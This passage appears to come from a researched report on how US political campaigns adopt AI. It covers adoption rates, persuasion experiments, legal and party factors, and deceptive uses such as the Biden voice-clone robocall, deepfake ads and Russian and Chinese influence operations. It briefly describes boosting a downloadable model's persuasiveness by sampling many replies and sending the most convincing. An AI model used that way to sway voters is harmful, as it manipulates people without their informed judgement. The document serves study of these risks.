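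The disagreement shrinks once "AI" is broken into separate uses. *The use of AI by election campaigns* (Foos, 2024) distinguishes drafting emails and texts, which AI had already made cheaper, from AI conversations with voters in many languages, which Foos expected in the near future. Office software is a reasonable guide to how quickly groups will adopt the first use. Mass texting, which had a lag of at least four years, is a closer guide to the second.

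#### What looking back can teach

Dommett and Power similarly recommend starting by defining exactly what a new technology is and which parts of it are old. When they and their colleagues defined data-driven campaigning, they saw that it had a long history, and the useful question became how the newest practices differed from older ones, such as choosing whom to send direct mail. They also think researchers contribute to the hype, because funding competitions reward projects about whatever threat is in the news.

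Their own forecast of slow AI adoption shows how much the choice of cases matters. They based it on research into data-driven campaigning, one of the most demanding tools in the record, and the skilled-use rows of the table also show that it spread slowly. The forecast was a poor guide to how quickly people would open a chatbot, but their doubt that parties would soon use AI to its full capacity may still prove right.

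They also wrote about parties, mostly outside the United States, and their evidence from those countries is a reason not to quote a single national figure. In *Understanding the modern election campaign*, Dommett and colleagues (2024) used spending disclosures from Britain's 2019 general election to ask whether its parties had entered a data-driven era, and whether some were further along than others. Earlier studies had found large differences in how much campaigners used data and how sophisticated their use was.

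Studying past campaigns is also getting harder. Dommett and Power report that campaigners have become warier of interviews, some sign non-disclosure agreements, and social media companies have cut off data that researchers relied on. The most recent cases may therefore end up the least well documented.

### The tool changes while it spreads

The AI that consultants used changed between spring 2025 and March 2026. In the later AAPC survey, 21 percent of consultants reported using Claude Code and 10 percent Codex, two AI tools for writing software that the earlier survey hadn't asked about. Fitting a curve to the two surveys assumes that AI is a single product with constant appeal. If the tools keep improving, use could rise faster than the curve predicts.

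Older tools changed as well. Campaign websites, for example, combined several features that spread at different speeds. According to The Bivings Group, between 2006 and 2008 the share of Senate campaign sites with audio or video rose from 54.5 to 83.6 percent, and the share with blogs rose from 23 to 40 percent. At those rates, going from 10 to 90 percent would take about 6 years for audio and video and 11 for blogs. By 2008, 98.5 percent of the sites could take donations.

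Measuring each ability's adoption on its own timeline solves much of the problem, but it leaves some abilities with little data. AI agents, for instance, have only one observation, the 13 percent of consultants who were actively using them in March 2026. One observation isn't enough to estimate k, so the only guide to how fast agents will spread is the record of other tools.

### Where AI fits and where it is faster

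AI is within the historical range for how soon most people in a group used a new tool at all. Most consultants had adopted it within two and a half years, compared with a median of four years for the older tools, but radio, television and Facebook were at least as quick. The adoption of AI-made ads also looks ordinary by historical standards. By the 2026 election, at most 22 percent of major-party nominees for Congress and governor had run one that researchers identified. Convincing AI video had been available for only about two years by then, and most of the older tools had not reached majority use that soon.

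AI has become part of routine work faster than earlier campaign tools did. House candidates created Facebook pages quickly but left many of them nearly empty. They had little reason to do more, since only 8 percent of Americans said they used social networks to learn about the 2008 campaigns, a figure Williams and Gulati cite. Even in close, well-staffed races, the web took up to eight years to become routine for research and press work. A majority of consultants were using AI weekly in under two and a half years and daily in a little over three. Even allowing for the difference between consultants and candidates, no older tool in the record has comparable figures for daily work.

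The data can't yet show whether skilled use of AI is spreading faster than skilled use of older tools did. The older tools took a median of at least ten years, and ChatGPT had been out for less than four by the 2026 elections.

A campaign first used an AI phone canvasser in 2023, so the earlier calculation gives about a 31 percent chance that most campaigns will be using AI to talk or text with voters by 2028. This is only a starting estimate, which forecasters should adjust for what is unusual about these tools, including the legal risk of AI voices and the low cost of a text.

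## What speeds uptake and what slows it

Consultants quickly adopted chatbots for their own work, but AI phone calls to voters are still rare. A base rate can't explain this gap between two uses of the same technology. The likely causes affect internal work, ads and conversations with voters differently, and a few speed up one use while slowing another.

### Competition and the losing side

Karpf's idea of "outparty innovation incentives" predicts that the party out of power will try new tools first. Defeat discredits the people and methods behind a party's last campaign, while winners have good reason to repeat what they did. Kreiss's account of the Democrats after Howard Dean's defeat in 2004 fits this well.

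AI is a poor fit for the theory that the losing party adopts new campaign technology faster. After the 2024 election Democrats held neither the White House nor either chamber of Congress, so under the theory their consultants should have been catching up. But Republican consultants' lead in daily AI use barely changed between the two AAPC surveys. Republicans could have formed their habits during ChatGPT's first two years, when they were the losing party under President Biden. That might explain their lead in early 2025, but not why they ran most of the AI ads of 2026 while they were in power.

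Losing may have more effect on whether individual candidates take up AI. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* predicts that AI will make the biggest difference for challengers in safe seats, who need attention. Ace Parsi, the West Virginia Democrat who disliked AI and used it anyway, is one such challenger. Andrew Cuomo, who had lost the Democratic primary for mayor of New York, opened his 2025 general election campaign with an AI ad that showed him driving a subway train and washing windows. His spokesman told the news outlet NOTUS that ads for the New Jersey governor's race were crowding the city's airwaves and the campaign wanted something that "broke through." A trailing candidate has less to lose from a stunt, and incumbents put out slightly less AI content than challengers.

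A close race can both speed and slow uptake. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told NOTUS that consultants expected to have to use AI more aggressively to stay competitive. But candidates in close races also fear mistakes, which is why many of them avoided interactive website features in 2002 and 2004. Competition should therefore speed the use of AI for internal work and ads more than for chatbots, whose mistakes appear under the candidate's name.

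### Cost, equipment and vendors

The National Republican Senatorial Committee told NOTUS that AI could save one skilled employee thousands of dollars and hours or even days of work. Tech for Campaigns, which helps Democrats with digital marketing, reported cutting its drafting time for fundraising appeals by a third in the 2024 cycle, according to Schneier on Security. Savings can be larger in research. *Forget Deepfakes* (Jackson and Martin, 2024) reports that Shamaine Daniels, the first candidate to use the AI phone canvasser Ashley, said a two-question poll cost $15,000 in 2023 and Ashley cost much less. Republicans have also begun polling simulated voters with a product called Aaru. Users told Axios that it was faster and cheaper than a real poll and modeled an area's voters well, but customers' praise is weak evidence of accuracy.

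Candidates' funding made almost no difference to how much AI content they put out. If saving money were the main reason to adopt AI, poor campaigns would be well ahead of rich ones. Chatbots are probably so cheap that price stops hardly anyone from using them, so other factors determine who does. Ads are a partial exception, because AI can make them cheaper to produce but doesn't lower the price of airtime. Julie Sweet of the AAPC told NOTUS that AI might appeal most to small campaigns that need many digital ads and don't have a $200,000 production budget.

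Vendors speed adoption when they add AI to software that campaigns already own. The DNC chose Gemini partly for this reason. But some established texting vendors have held back. Josh Justice, who runs Peerly, told NPR that AI could analyze data or guide volunteers but that he didn't think it was ethical to let it talk to voters. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which serves progressive groups, said the risk of false or "horrific" statements in a candidate's voice outweighed the benefits.

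Newer companies have taken up the business instead. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025, its first year. It aimed for more than 100 in 2026 and had reached about 50 by July. That is fast growth, but 50 campaigns are a tiny share of those in a federal election cycle.

### Experiments on AI persuasion

Campaigns have another reason to adopt conversational AI if it changes minds, and since 2025 researchers have produced good evidence that it can. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports a study in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved their ratings about 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had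 no persuasive conversation.

Conversations with an AI model were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Telling the AI to supply facts and evidence worked better than telling it to tell stories or appeal to moral values. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point, so a campaign's detailed voter data may do little to make a chatbot more persuasive.

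A study in *Nature* the same year, led by Hause Lin, tested whether chats with AI changed support for candidates. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that US chats of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points out of 100. Trump supporters moved almost four points toward Kamala Harris, and Harris supporters moved a little over two toward Trump, according to Brewminate. The average shift was about ten points in Canada and Poland, and 10 to 14 points on legalizing psychedelics in a US state. Americans probably moved less on the presidential race because they already had firm opinions of both candidates.

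#### Compared with ads and with people

Campaigns need to know whether AI works better than their current methods. In two experiments from late 2024 and early 2025, chatbots persuaded people about as well as videos, including real campaign ads (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*). Newer models did better. In an August 2025 test of four of them, chatbots raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video ad (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*).

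On the minimum wage, the results were 13.6 points to 5.9, but the ad failed to load in that experiment, so the researchers substituted an adjusted figure from their earlier study. The comparison also favors the chatbot in one respect, because an ad lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the AI.

In a harder test, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) randomly matched British participants with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. Each pair discussed one of ten policies by text, for a median of 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had helped choose the issues, had spent about eight hours on paid research and were competing for a top prize of £1,000. The control group chatted with an AI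 about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Coaching helped the debaters only slightly. The AI lost its lead over them when the researchers made it write messages of about 50 words and wait about 90 seconds before sending each one. Without those limits, its replies averaged 294 words, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

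This matters for campaign texting. The head of Convos told NPR that the era of long political texts was over, and his company's bots open with a sentence and a question. If their later messages are also short, a texting bot may persuade about as well as a skilled person, and its advantage would be talking to thousands of voters at once.

The researchers also tested fundraising. They gave each participant a £1 bonus and, after the conversation, let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. AI raised 21 pence more per person than the control group, and professional canvassers raised 7 pence more. Campaigns may care about this result more than the others, because they can count donations but can't see whether someone has changed their mind. But giving a small windfall to charity is easier than giving one's own money to a politician.

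Most of the effect on opinions faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the *Science* study, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A campaign would therefore do best to hold these conversations in the last few weeks before the vote, when it has the least time to learn a new tool.

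### Why the effect may shrink in a campaign

All of these participants had agreed to join a study, and most were paid. Voters haven't agreed to anything, and a campaign first has to get them to answer. David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* and *Nature* studies, calls this a high bar to clear in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The average effect on everyone a campaign contacts is:

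average effect = share who have a conversation × effect on those who do

In three sources, about 1 percent of people reached or texts sent led to a conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues ran an ad on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to talk with a chatbot. The ad reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages. In a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, a Democratic-aligned group hired the texting company Convos to text more than a million voters and got more than 10,000 conversations, according to Deseret News. Vector Political, another texting company, told NPR it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations.

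Suppose a campaign texts a million voters, 1 percent of them talk with its chatbot, and the chatbot wins over 5 percent of those who do. The campaign gains 500 supporters, or 0.05 percent of the voters it texted. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would add only 500 more, whereas getting 10 percent of voters to talk with it would add 4,500. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes this argument about digital content in general.

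People who reply also differ from those who don't. Some may already support the candidate, and others may only want to argue. Chen, Kalla and colleagues noticed that people they recruited through Meta were less willing to engage with the chatbot than paid survey participants were.

They also estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by online video ad. They assumed that a chatbot would work as well in a campaign as in the experiment, but that an ad would keep only 1 percent of its effect. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. The median was 14 percent, which would cut the cost of an ad to about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the cost of a chatbot.

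At 14 percent, an ad would win over about 0.7 percent of its viewers. In experiments cited in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), campaign ads moved vote choice by the same amount, though the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The cost comparison is therefore too uncertain for a campaign to use in deciding which to buy.

The research has probably helped texting companies win clients, since their salespeople can now cite large randomized experiments. It can't have done much to increase consultants' internal use of AI, because most of them had adopted it before the strongest results appeared.

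### Short campaigns and how consultants earn money

Some of the political professionals whom Jackson and Martin interviewed in early 2024 expected politics to adopt AI more slowly than other industries, because campaigns have no permanent staff and no training system. This hardly slows the adoption of chatbots, which anyone can learn to use in an afternoon, but it matters more for automated workflows that take months to set up and test. A firm can use such a workflow for years, while a campaign closes in November and loses much of what its staff learned. An episode of the Campaign Trend Podcast's *The Disclaimer Effect* describes larger consulting firms as pulling ahead on AI agents, though the AAPC survey doesn't clearly show this.

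How consultants are paid can also favor older media. Media consultants have traditionally taken a percentage of what a client spends on airtime. At a hypothetical 10 percent, a consultant earns $100,000 from a $1 million television buy but $5,000 from a $50,000 texting program, and so has little reason to recommend texting. The same consultant has no reason to refuse an AI-made television ad, because the commission comes from the airtime. Writers and production firms who bill for their time stand to lose more from AI-made ads.

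Clients may object too. The Democratic consultant Topher Williams told NOTUS that smart campaigns won't want to hire a firm that relies too heavily on AI. These incentives are plausible, but there are no figures on how much they have slowed adoption.

### Voters' distrust

American voters say they dislike AI in politics. NOTUS reported that in a September 2025 Pew Research Center poll, 71 percent said they would like a candidate less if AI had written the candidate's speech. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) cites a Marist University poll in which 85 percent expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. People often don't act on such answers, so experiments are more useful than polls.

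The AAPC's research foundation put AI disclaimers on a mix of real and fake videos. Viewers trusted the labeled videos less and were less receptive to their message. According to the Campaign Trend Podcast, the label damaged an ad's credibility even when the ad was made traditionally, and it was least helpful to the viewers who knew the least about AI.

The experiment is better evidence that labels backfire than that AI ads do, because it tested disclaimers, which most AI ads don't carry. FiftyPlusOne nonetheless took it as evidence that AI ads might backfire. The result gives sponsors a reason to leave the label off wherever the law lets them. The AAPC also represents the people who would have to add the labels, and the published summaries don't say how large the effects were.

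For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with wanted to talk to them about an issue they cared about. They randomly varied whether the campaign used a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or persuade. People rated their reactions on seven-point scales, and the table gives the average change when an AI replaced the human.

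| Reaction | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Outreach is acceptable | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Negative view of the organization behind it | +0.55 | +0.48 |
| Would avoid the campaign in future | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Outreach threatens my freedom to decide | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Willing to take part | No clear change | No clear change |

People disapproved of the chatbot but were about as willing to talk to it as to a person. Since they only read a description, this doesn't show how many would answer a real text.

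Other experiments suggest that a backlash against campaigns' use of AI need not make the AI's arguments less persuasive. In one of the early chatbot studies by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, an AI that admitted to being an AI was just as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. Participants in the *Nature* study all knew they were talking to an AI. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes work in which people were more open to an opposing view when they thought it came from an AI. These results are compatible with Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's, because a voter can accept an argument about taxes and still think less of the campaign for using AI to make it. An advocacy group that cares only about the issue may accept that, but candidates have more to lose because they also need voters' goodwill.

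Distrust has made some campaigns secretive. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that clients don't want publicity, partly to protect their methods and partly because nobody knows how the public will react. Distrust has done less to stop AI ads, perhaps because sponsors don't always aim them at undecided voters. FiftyPlusOne speculates that AI videos featuring the California candidate Spencer Pratt mainly excited online supporters, who can bring in money and attention even if most voters dislike the videos.

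### State laws and federal rules

By June 2026 at least 29 states had restricted AI in campaign ads, according to FiftyPlusOne. But many of the restrictions apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election, and many cover only media meant to injure a candidate or deceive voters. Courts have blocked two state laws on free speech grounds, according to the Campaign Trend Podcast.

Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election, and a broader disclosure bill passed the state House in 2025 but stalled in the Senate, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Sponsors can therefore run deepfakes earlier. In June 2026 Citizens for Sanity, a group aligned with Trump, announced a six-figure purchase of ads with an AI version of James Talarico singing in a dress. PolitiFact found that the group's AI ads had gained about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by June 22, more than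 four months before the vote. Laws like Texas's seem to affect the timing and labeling of ads more than their number, and researchers have found no clear sign that state laws had reduced AI content by 2025.

Rules on chatbot conversations are newer. In North Dakota and California, a campaign's chatbot has to identify itself in its first message, according to NPR. The persuasion experiments suggest that this disclosure won't make the chatbot much less convincing once a voter is talking to it, but it might reduce the number who reply. Nobody has published a test of that on real campaign texts.

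The FCC's ban on AI voices in robocalls has probably had a larger effect, by steering vendors from phone calls to texts. That shift may have other causes too. Daniels told Jackson and Martin that Ashley's longest conversation lasted about three minutes, and many people no longer answer calls from strangers. Still, one Republican operative told Axios that AI agents persuading voters by phone were on the horizon.

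### AI companies' own rules

In January 2024 OpenAI barred people from using its technology to build tools for political campaigning. That month it suspended the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a Democrat running for president. Anthropic also broadly banned campaign content, then narrowed the ban in 2025 to deception and voter targeting.

Consultants have largely kept using AI despite company rules, and most use ChatGPT. Much of that use is research and office writing, which the rules probably allow, and a company would struggle to tell a consultant's memo from anyone else's.

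Model refusals are little obstacle to political persuasion. In the August 2025 experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI never refused to argue the assigned side. But the requests came from researchers and concerned policies, so a company might still cut off a campaign that used its model to promote a candidate.

A vendor could then switch to a model that anyone can download and run. In the *Science* study, researchers made a small model of this kind about 50 percent more persuasive by having it write at least 12 replies at each turn and sending the one most likely to change the person's mind. It then matched or beat an older version of GPT-4o. Company rules could delay a chatbot that talks with thousands of voters, since that much traffic is easy to notice, but they can't keep persuasive AI from campaigns for long.

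### Why Republicans use AI more

Democrats were ahead on Facebook in 2008 and on voter data for years afterward, which doesn't support Santalucia's claim to NPR that Republicans are more willing to try new technology. The difference between the parties on AI must have more to do with AI itself or with the parties as they are now.

Several people think the politics of AI slow its uptake among Democrats. Eric Wilson, who trains Republican campaigns to use AI, told NPR that arguments over its environmental effects and its threat to workers weigh more heavily on Democrats. Zohran Mamdani attacked Andrew Cuomo's ad for replacing filmmakers with AI. The Texas Tribune reported that when critics said an ad for Jasmine Crockett had an AI-made crowd, her campaign replied that union labor had helped create the ad. Democratic operatives also told Axios that they worried about privacy and their own jobs.

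Democratic voters are somewhat more hostile to AI as well. In a May 2026 poll by Siena University and *The New York Times*, cited by FiftyPlusOne, 42 percent of Democrats and 27 percent of Republicans called it mostly bad. Few voters in either party called it mostly good.

The Republican president posts AI videos himself. Axios and FiftyPlusOne both suggest that his example encourages other Republicans, and Mike Collins used it to defend his deepfake. The two parties' consultants differ less in their ethical standards than the parties do in their advertising. In AAPC figures reported by FiftyPlusOne, 68 percent of Republican consultants and 56 percent of Democratic ones thought a fully AI-made ad was ethical if it disclosed the use of AI. Without disclosure, the shares were 20 and 11 percent.

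The DNC's ban on ChatGPT and Claude is better seen as a sign of the party's caution than as a cause of it. The ban covers only the committee's own staff, and a DNC official told Axios that staff use of AI had grown under the policy.

The Republican lead in using AI is very large in ads, smaller in consultants' daily work and almost absent from candidates' websites and posts. This pattern fits better with Democrats' fear of criticism from their own side, together with Trump's example, than with a general objection to AI among Democrats. Both the fear and the example matter most for AI that voters can see. A general objection should also have kept Democrats from using AI on their websites, where hardly anyone would notice it. Worries about jobs may explain the smaller gap in consultants' daily work.

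Part of the gap in ads may come from a few large sponsors, whose choices could change quickly. The website figures also end in 2025, before most of the ads appeared. Some Democrats were early users of AI conversations, including Daniels in Pennsylvania, Parsi in West Virginia and the group that hired Convos in Wisconsin. Nobody has counted such conversations by party, so the Republican lead in ads may not extend to them.

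### Which causes affect which uses

The entries below are judgments based on the evidence above. Those for consultants' pay and AI companies' rules are the least certain.

| Cause | Internal use | Ads | Conversations with voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing in a race | Little sign of an effect | Speeds | Speeds |
| Close race | Speeds | Speeds | Could do either |
| Low cost, no new equipment | Speeds strongly | Speeds production, but airtime costs the same | Speeds |
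| Established vendors | Speed | Little evidence | Slow, where they refuse to offer it |
| Evidence of persuasion | Little effect | Little effect | Probably speeds |
| Short campaigns, little training | Slows skilled use | Little effect | Slows |
| Consultants' pay | Slows work billed by the hour | Slows little | Slows, where it competes with television |
| Voters' distrust | Little effect | Slows somewhat and discourages labels | Slows, or keeps use secret |
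| State laws | Little effect | Change timing and labels | Require disclosure in some states |
| Federal rules on AI calls | No effect | No effect | Slow phone calls and favor texting |
| AI companies' rules | Little effect | Little effect | May slow |
| Democratic Party culture | Slows somewhat among Democrats | Slows most among Democrats | Unclear |

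## Deceptive and covert use, who starts and how soon

Fear of embarrassment holds back many open uses of AI in campaigns. People who hide their identity have less to fear, so deceptive uses could arrive sooner than open ones. In the best documented cases, someone misused a new ability within about a year of its general release, but how quickly others followed has varied much more.

### Hard cases

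Misuse, as defined earlier, deceives people about who is speaking, what someone said or did, or how many people hold a view. According to *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026), the AI clips of James Talarico reading his own posts came from a March 2026 ad by the National Republican Senatorial Committee. They can mislead viewers only about whether he read the posts aloud. A clear label fixes that, but not if it is in tiny type or someone crops it out before reposting the clip. The AI version can also add a smirk or a sneer that wasn't in the written post.

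An unlabeled video of an opponent saying invented words, such as Mike Collins's deepfake of Jon Ossoff, is clearly misuse.

Satire is harder to judge. A Citizens for Sanity ad shows Talarico in a dress singing a parody of "My Favorite Things," and hardly anyone will believe he did that. But the lyrics say he favors "changing the gender of all your offspring," although he had said in an interview that June that he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors. Misrepresenting an opponent's position is dishonest, but it is an old practice and falls outside this definition unless viewers think he sang the words. Another ad from the group, which shows him as a street preacher calling Jesus "a radical feminist," is closer to misuse because some viewers could mistake it for a real clip.

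A joke can also become misuse when someone else shares it. In 2024 Donald Trump posted AI images of women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts, some from a post labeled as satire, alongside real photographs of one such supporter. A reader could easily have concluded that many Taylor Swift fans were backing him.

A chatbot that lets a voter believe it is a volunteer deceives the voter about who is speaking, even if everything it says is true. *Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025) reports that three presidential campaigns in the 2024 cycle offered chatbots as AI doubles of their candidates. A chatbot openly presented this way doesn't deceive voters about who is speaking. An invented supporter in an ad deceives people about how many others hold a view, unless the ad discloses that the supporter is invented, in which case it is no more deceptive than an ad with a paid actor.

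### What consultants say is ethical

The AAPC surveys covered two such uses: invented voter testimonials and AI audio of a candidate's printed quotation. The table shows the share of consultants who called each use ethical, with and without disclosure in the ad.

| Use | All, 2025 | All, 2026 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio of a printed quotation, disclosed | 42% | 48% | 45% | 48% |
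| Audio of a printed quotation, not disclosed | 10% | 14% | 13% | 19% |
| Invented testimonials, disclosed | 21% | 21% | 18% | 26% |
| Invented testimonials, not disclosed | 3% | 5% | 3% | 6% |

The small rises in the two undisclosed uses could easily be due to chance, because the 2026 figures of 14 and 5 percent represent about 30 and 11 people. Among consultants who use AI daily, 17 percent accepted undisclosed audio, compared with 10 percent of the rest.

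These answers only roughly indicate what consultants would do. The audio question was about words the candidate really had said, and fewer consultants would probably approve of invented ones. But people may do things for a client that they would call unethical in a survey. One Democratic consultant who had judged the Pollies, the association's advertising awards, wrote of seeing entries with falsified video of opposing candidates.

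A small minority of consultants can also influence many campaigns. If a campaign hires three consultants at random, there is a 36 percent chance that at least one considers undisclosed audio ethical. That consultant could suggest using it, though the candidate or manager might still refuse.

### The New Hampshire call

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters got a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The voice said, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election," falsely implying that people who voted in the primary couldn't vote in November.

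Steve Kramer, a political consultant who said he had worked on campaigns in 38 states, arranged the call. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), he emailed a script on the Saturday morning to an acquaintance in New Orleans, a street magician. The magician cloned Biden's voice with ElevenLabs software and sent back two versions 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. PolitiFact reported that the magician later said the audio had taken him 20 minutes and cost $1 to make.

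Kramer got the rest from ordinary campaign suppliers and records. A robocall company made 9,581 calls for him on the Sunday evening. He set the caller ID to the number of a former state Democratic chair, which he had found in a campaign finance filing. The former chair was helping to run a drive for Democrats to write in Biden, who was not on the ballot, and spent the next two days trying to correct the message.

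Kramer later testified that he had wanted to warn the public about AI, but his behavior at the time doesn't fit that account well. He told the magician that nobody could trace the call and texted him "shhhhhhh" with a link to a news story about it. He took public responsibility five weeks after the call, and only once the magician had gone to the press.

Investigators traced the calls within 16 days through Lingo Telecom, the company that first carried them, to the equipment that placed them. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID. It checked 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the offense was so serious. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million.

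In June 2025 a state jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). His lawyers had argued that the national party hadn't sanctioned the primary and that Biden wasn't a declared candidate in it. Kramer said he would not pay the FCC's fine. In a civil case brought by the League of Women Voters and three voters, a federal court awarded the voters damages and permanently barred him from sending deceptive AI robocalls.

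The call became famous partly because nobody repeated it, as PolitiFact noted at the end of 2024. The penalties may have deterred others, who may also have seen little to gain. Nobody has shown that the call kept voters at home, and Biden won the primary on write-in votes.

### Deepfakes in campaign ads

Jackson and Harper interviewed 20 consultants, vendors and other insiders in late 2024 and found that most misuse of AI in that year's US elections had not come from campaigns.

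That restraint weakened within about a year. Collins released his deepfake of Ossoff in November 2025. By May 2026, deepfake ads were attacking both Thomas Massie and Ed Gallrein in a Republican House primary in Kentucky. In June, Citizens for Sanity released six AI ads mocking Talarico within several days. By then, a candidate, a national party committee and an outside group had all used lifelike video of an opponent doing things that never happened.

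Unlike Kramer, who hid his role, these sponsors put their names to their ads, so any deception was about what an opponent had said or done, not about who was paying. They also had less reason to hide, because the law rarely restricted such ads.

How common such ads are is harder to say, because the published counts of AI-made ads don't separate fabricated speeches from harmless uses.

### A Russian-linked site before and after AI

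DC Weekly was made to look like a small American news site, with invented journalists. In December 2023, the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) measures what changed when the site adopted generative AI.

Until September 20, 2023, the site's operators copied articles almost word for word, mainly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From then on, they used AI to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the switch because the operators accidentally published some of the model's notes. One was a note that an article favored Republicans and Trump, as instructed. Others showed that the operators also had AI score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to use.

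The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times as high as in the site's busier months before it. They chose those months because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and using that period would have exaggerated the gain. They couldn't rule out that something else, such as the number of staff, had changed at the same time.

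They also concluded that the site covered a wider range of topics. They used a statistical model to estimate what share of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the article's entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₂₈ ln p₂₈)

Here p₁ is the first topic's share of the article, p₂ is the second's, and so on. An article about a single topic scores 0, and one split evenly between two topics scores 0.69. The average rose about 55 percent, from 0.29 to 0.45, though the researchers call this almost double.

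This is weak evidence that the site covered a broader range of topics, because it measures the mix of topics within each article. If half of a site's articles were purely about guns and half purely about farming, its average would be zero. The change in sources is better evidence, as is a separate analysis that found much more content about guns and crime in October than in June. That increase remained after the researchers accounted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

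To test persuasion, they showed 880 American adults articles about Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance, and readers of both sets found the site equally credible. The test used only ten articles from each period, all on one subject, so it could have missed a modest difference.

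The study doesn't show that AI brought the site more readers. The site's most successful stories were a dozen or so carefully made fabrications, such as one about Ukraine's president buying luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated that story on social media, including members of Congress. The AI articles were probably mostly filler that made the site look like a real newspaper to people who followed a link to a fabrication.

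### Covert operations in OpenAI's reports

A covert operator is a state agency, contractor or private group that hides its identity while trying to influence opinion. Such operators are well placed to try new tools early. RUSI's *Can AI help Russia Decisively Improve its Information War Against the West?* notes that experiments with AI are cheap and carry few consequences for pro-Russian groups. Many covert operators also have permanent staff and don't have to close after an election.

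Covert operators who use AI still need an audience. When OpenAI published its first report on covert influence operations in May 2024, its investigator Ben Nimmo said the operators were using AI alongside human work. In a story carried by Michigan Public (2024), he said AI helped them write more and translate better, but didn't help with their main problem, getting the material in front of people in a credible way. CyberScoop reported an early example from Doppelganger, a Russian network that posted articles, some of them probably AI-written, and drew at most a handful of views per post. But the same story cited a Microsoft finding that Chinese AI-made images had drawn more engagement from real users.

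OpenAI often rates how much attention an operation gets on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised before he joined the company. The scale runs from One to Six. An operation rated One stays on one platform and reaches nobody outside its own circle. Ratings rise as operations spread to other platforms, the news media and prominent people. The table covers operations from four reports published in 2026.

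| Report | Operation | Main known use of ChatGPT | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Russian network linked to the "Rybar" brand | Writing and translating posts | Tens of thousands of views for some posts, almost none for others |
| June | Two operations from China | Short comments and cartoons | Little or none (Category One) |
| August | Russian promoters of a supposed institute in Israel | Posts promoting its articles | Few views per post, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers for typical Telegram channels (low Category Three) |
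| October | Russian front organization in Latin America | Reports to superiors | Stories picked up by news outlets (Category Five) |
| October | Iranian operators posing as journalists | Editing and pitching articles | Nearly 100 articles in real outlets |

For OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), investigators compared posts that the Russian network had generated in the same batch. The posting account's popularity seemed to matter more than the use of AI. The June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes operators who posed as ordinary Americans and blamed data centers for higher electricity bills. They probably worked for a private technology company with Chinese provincial governments as clients, so covert operations use vendors too.

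The promoters in the August report were building up an organization called the International Burke Institute. It claimed on its website to have famous experts, but OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). The promoters had used ChatGPT to write posts advertising the site, not the articles on it.

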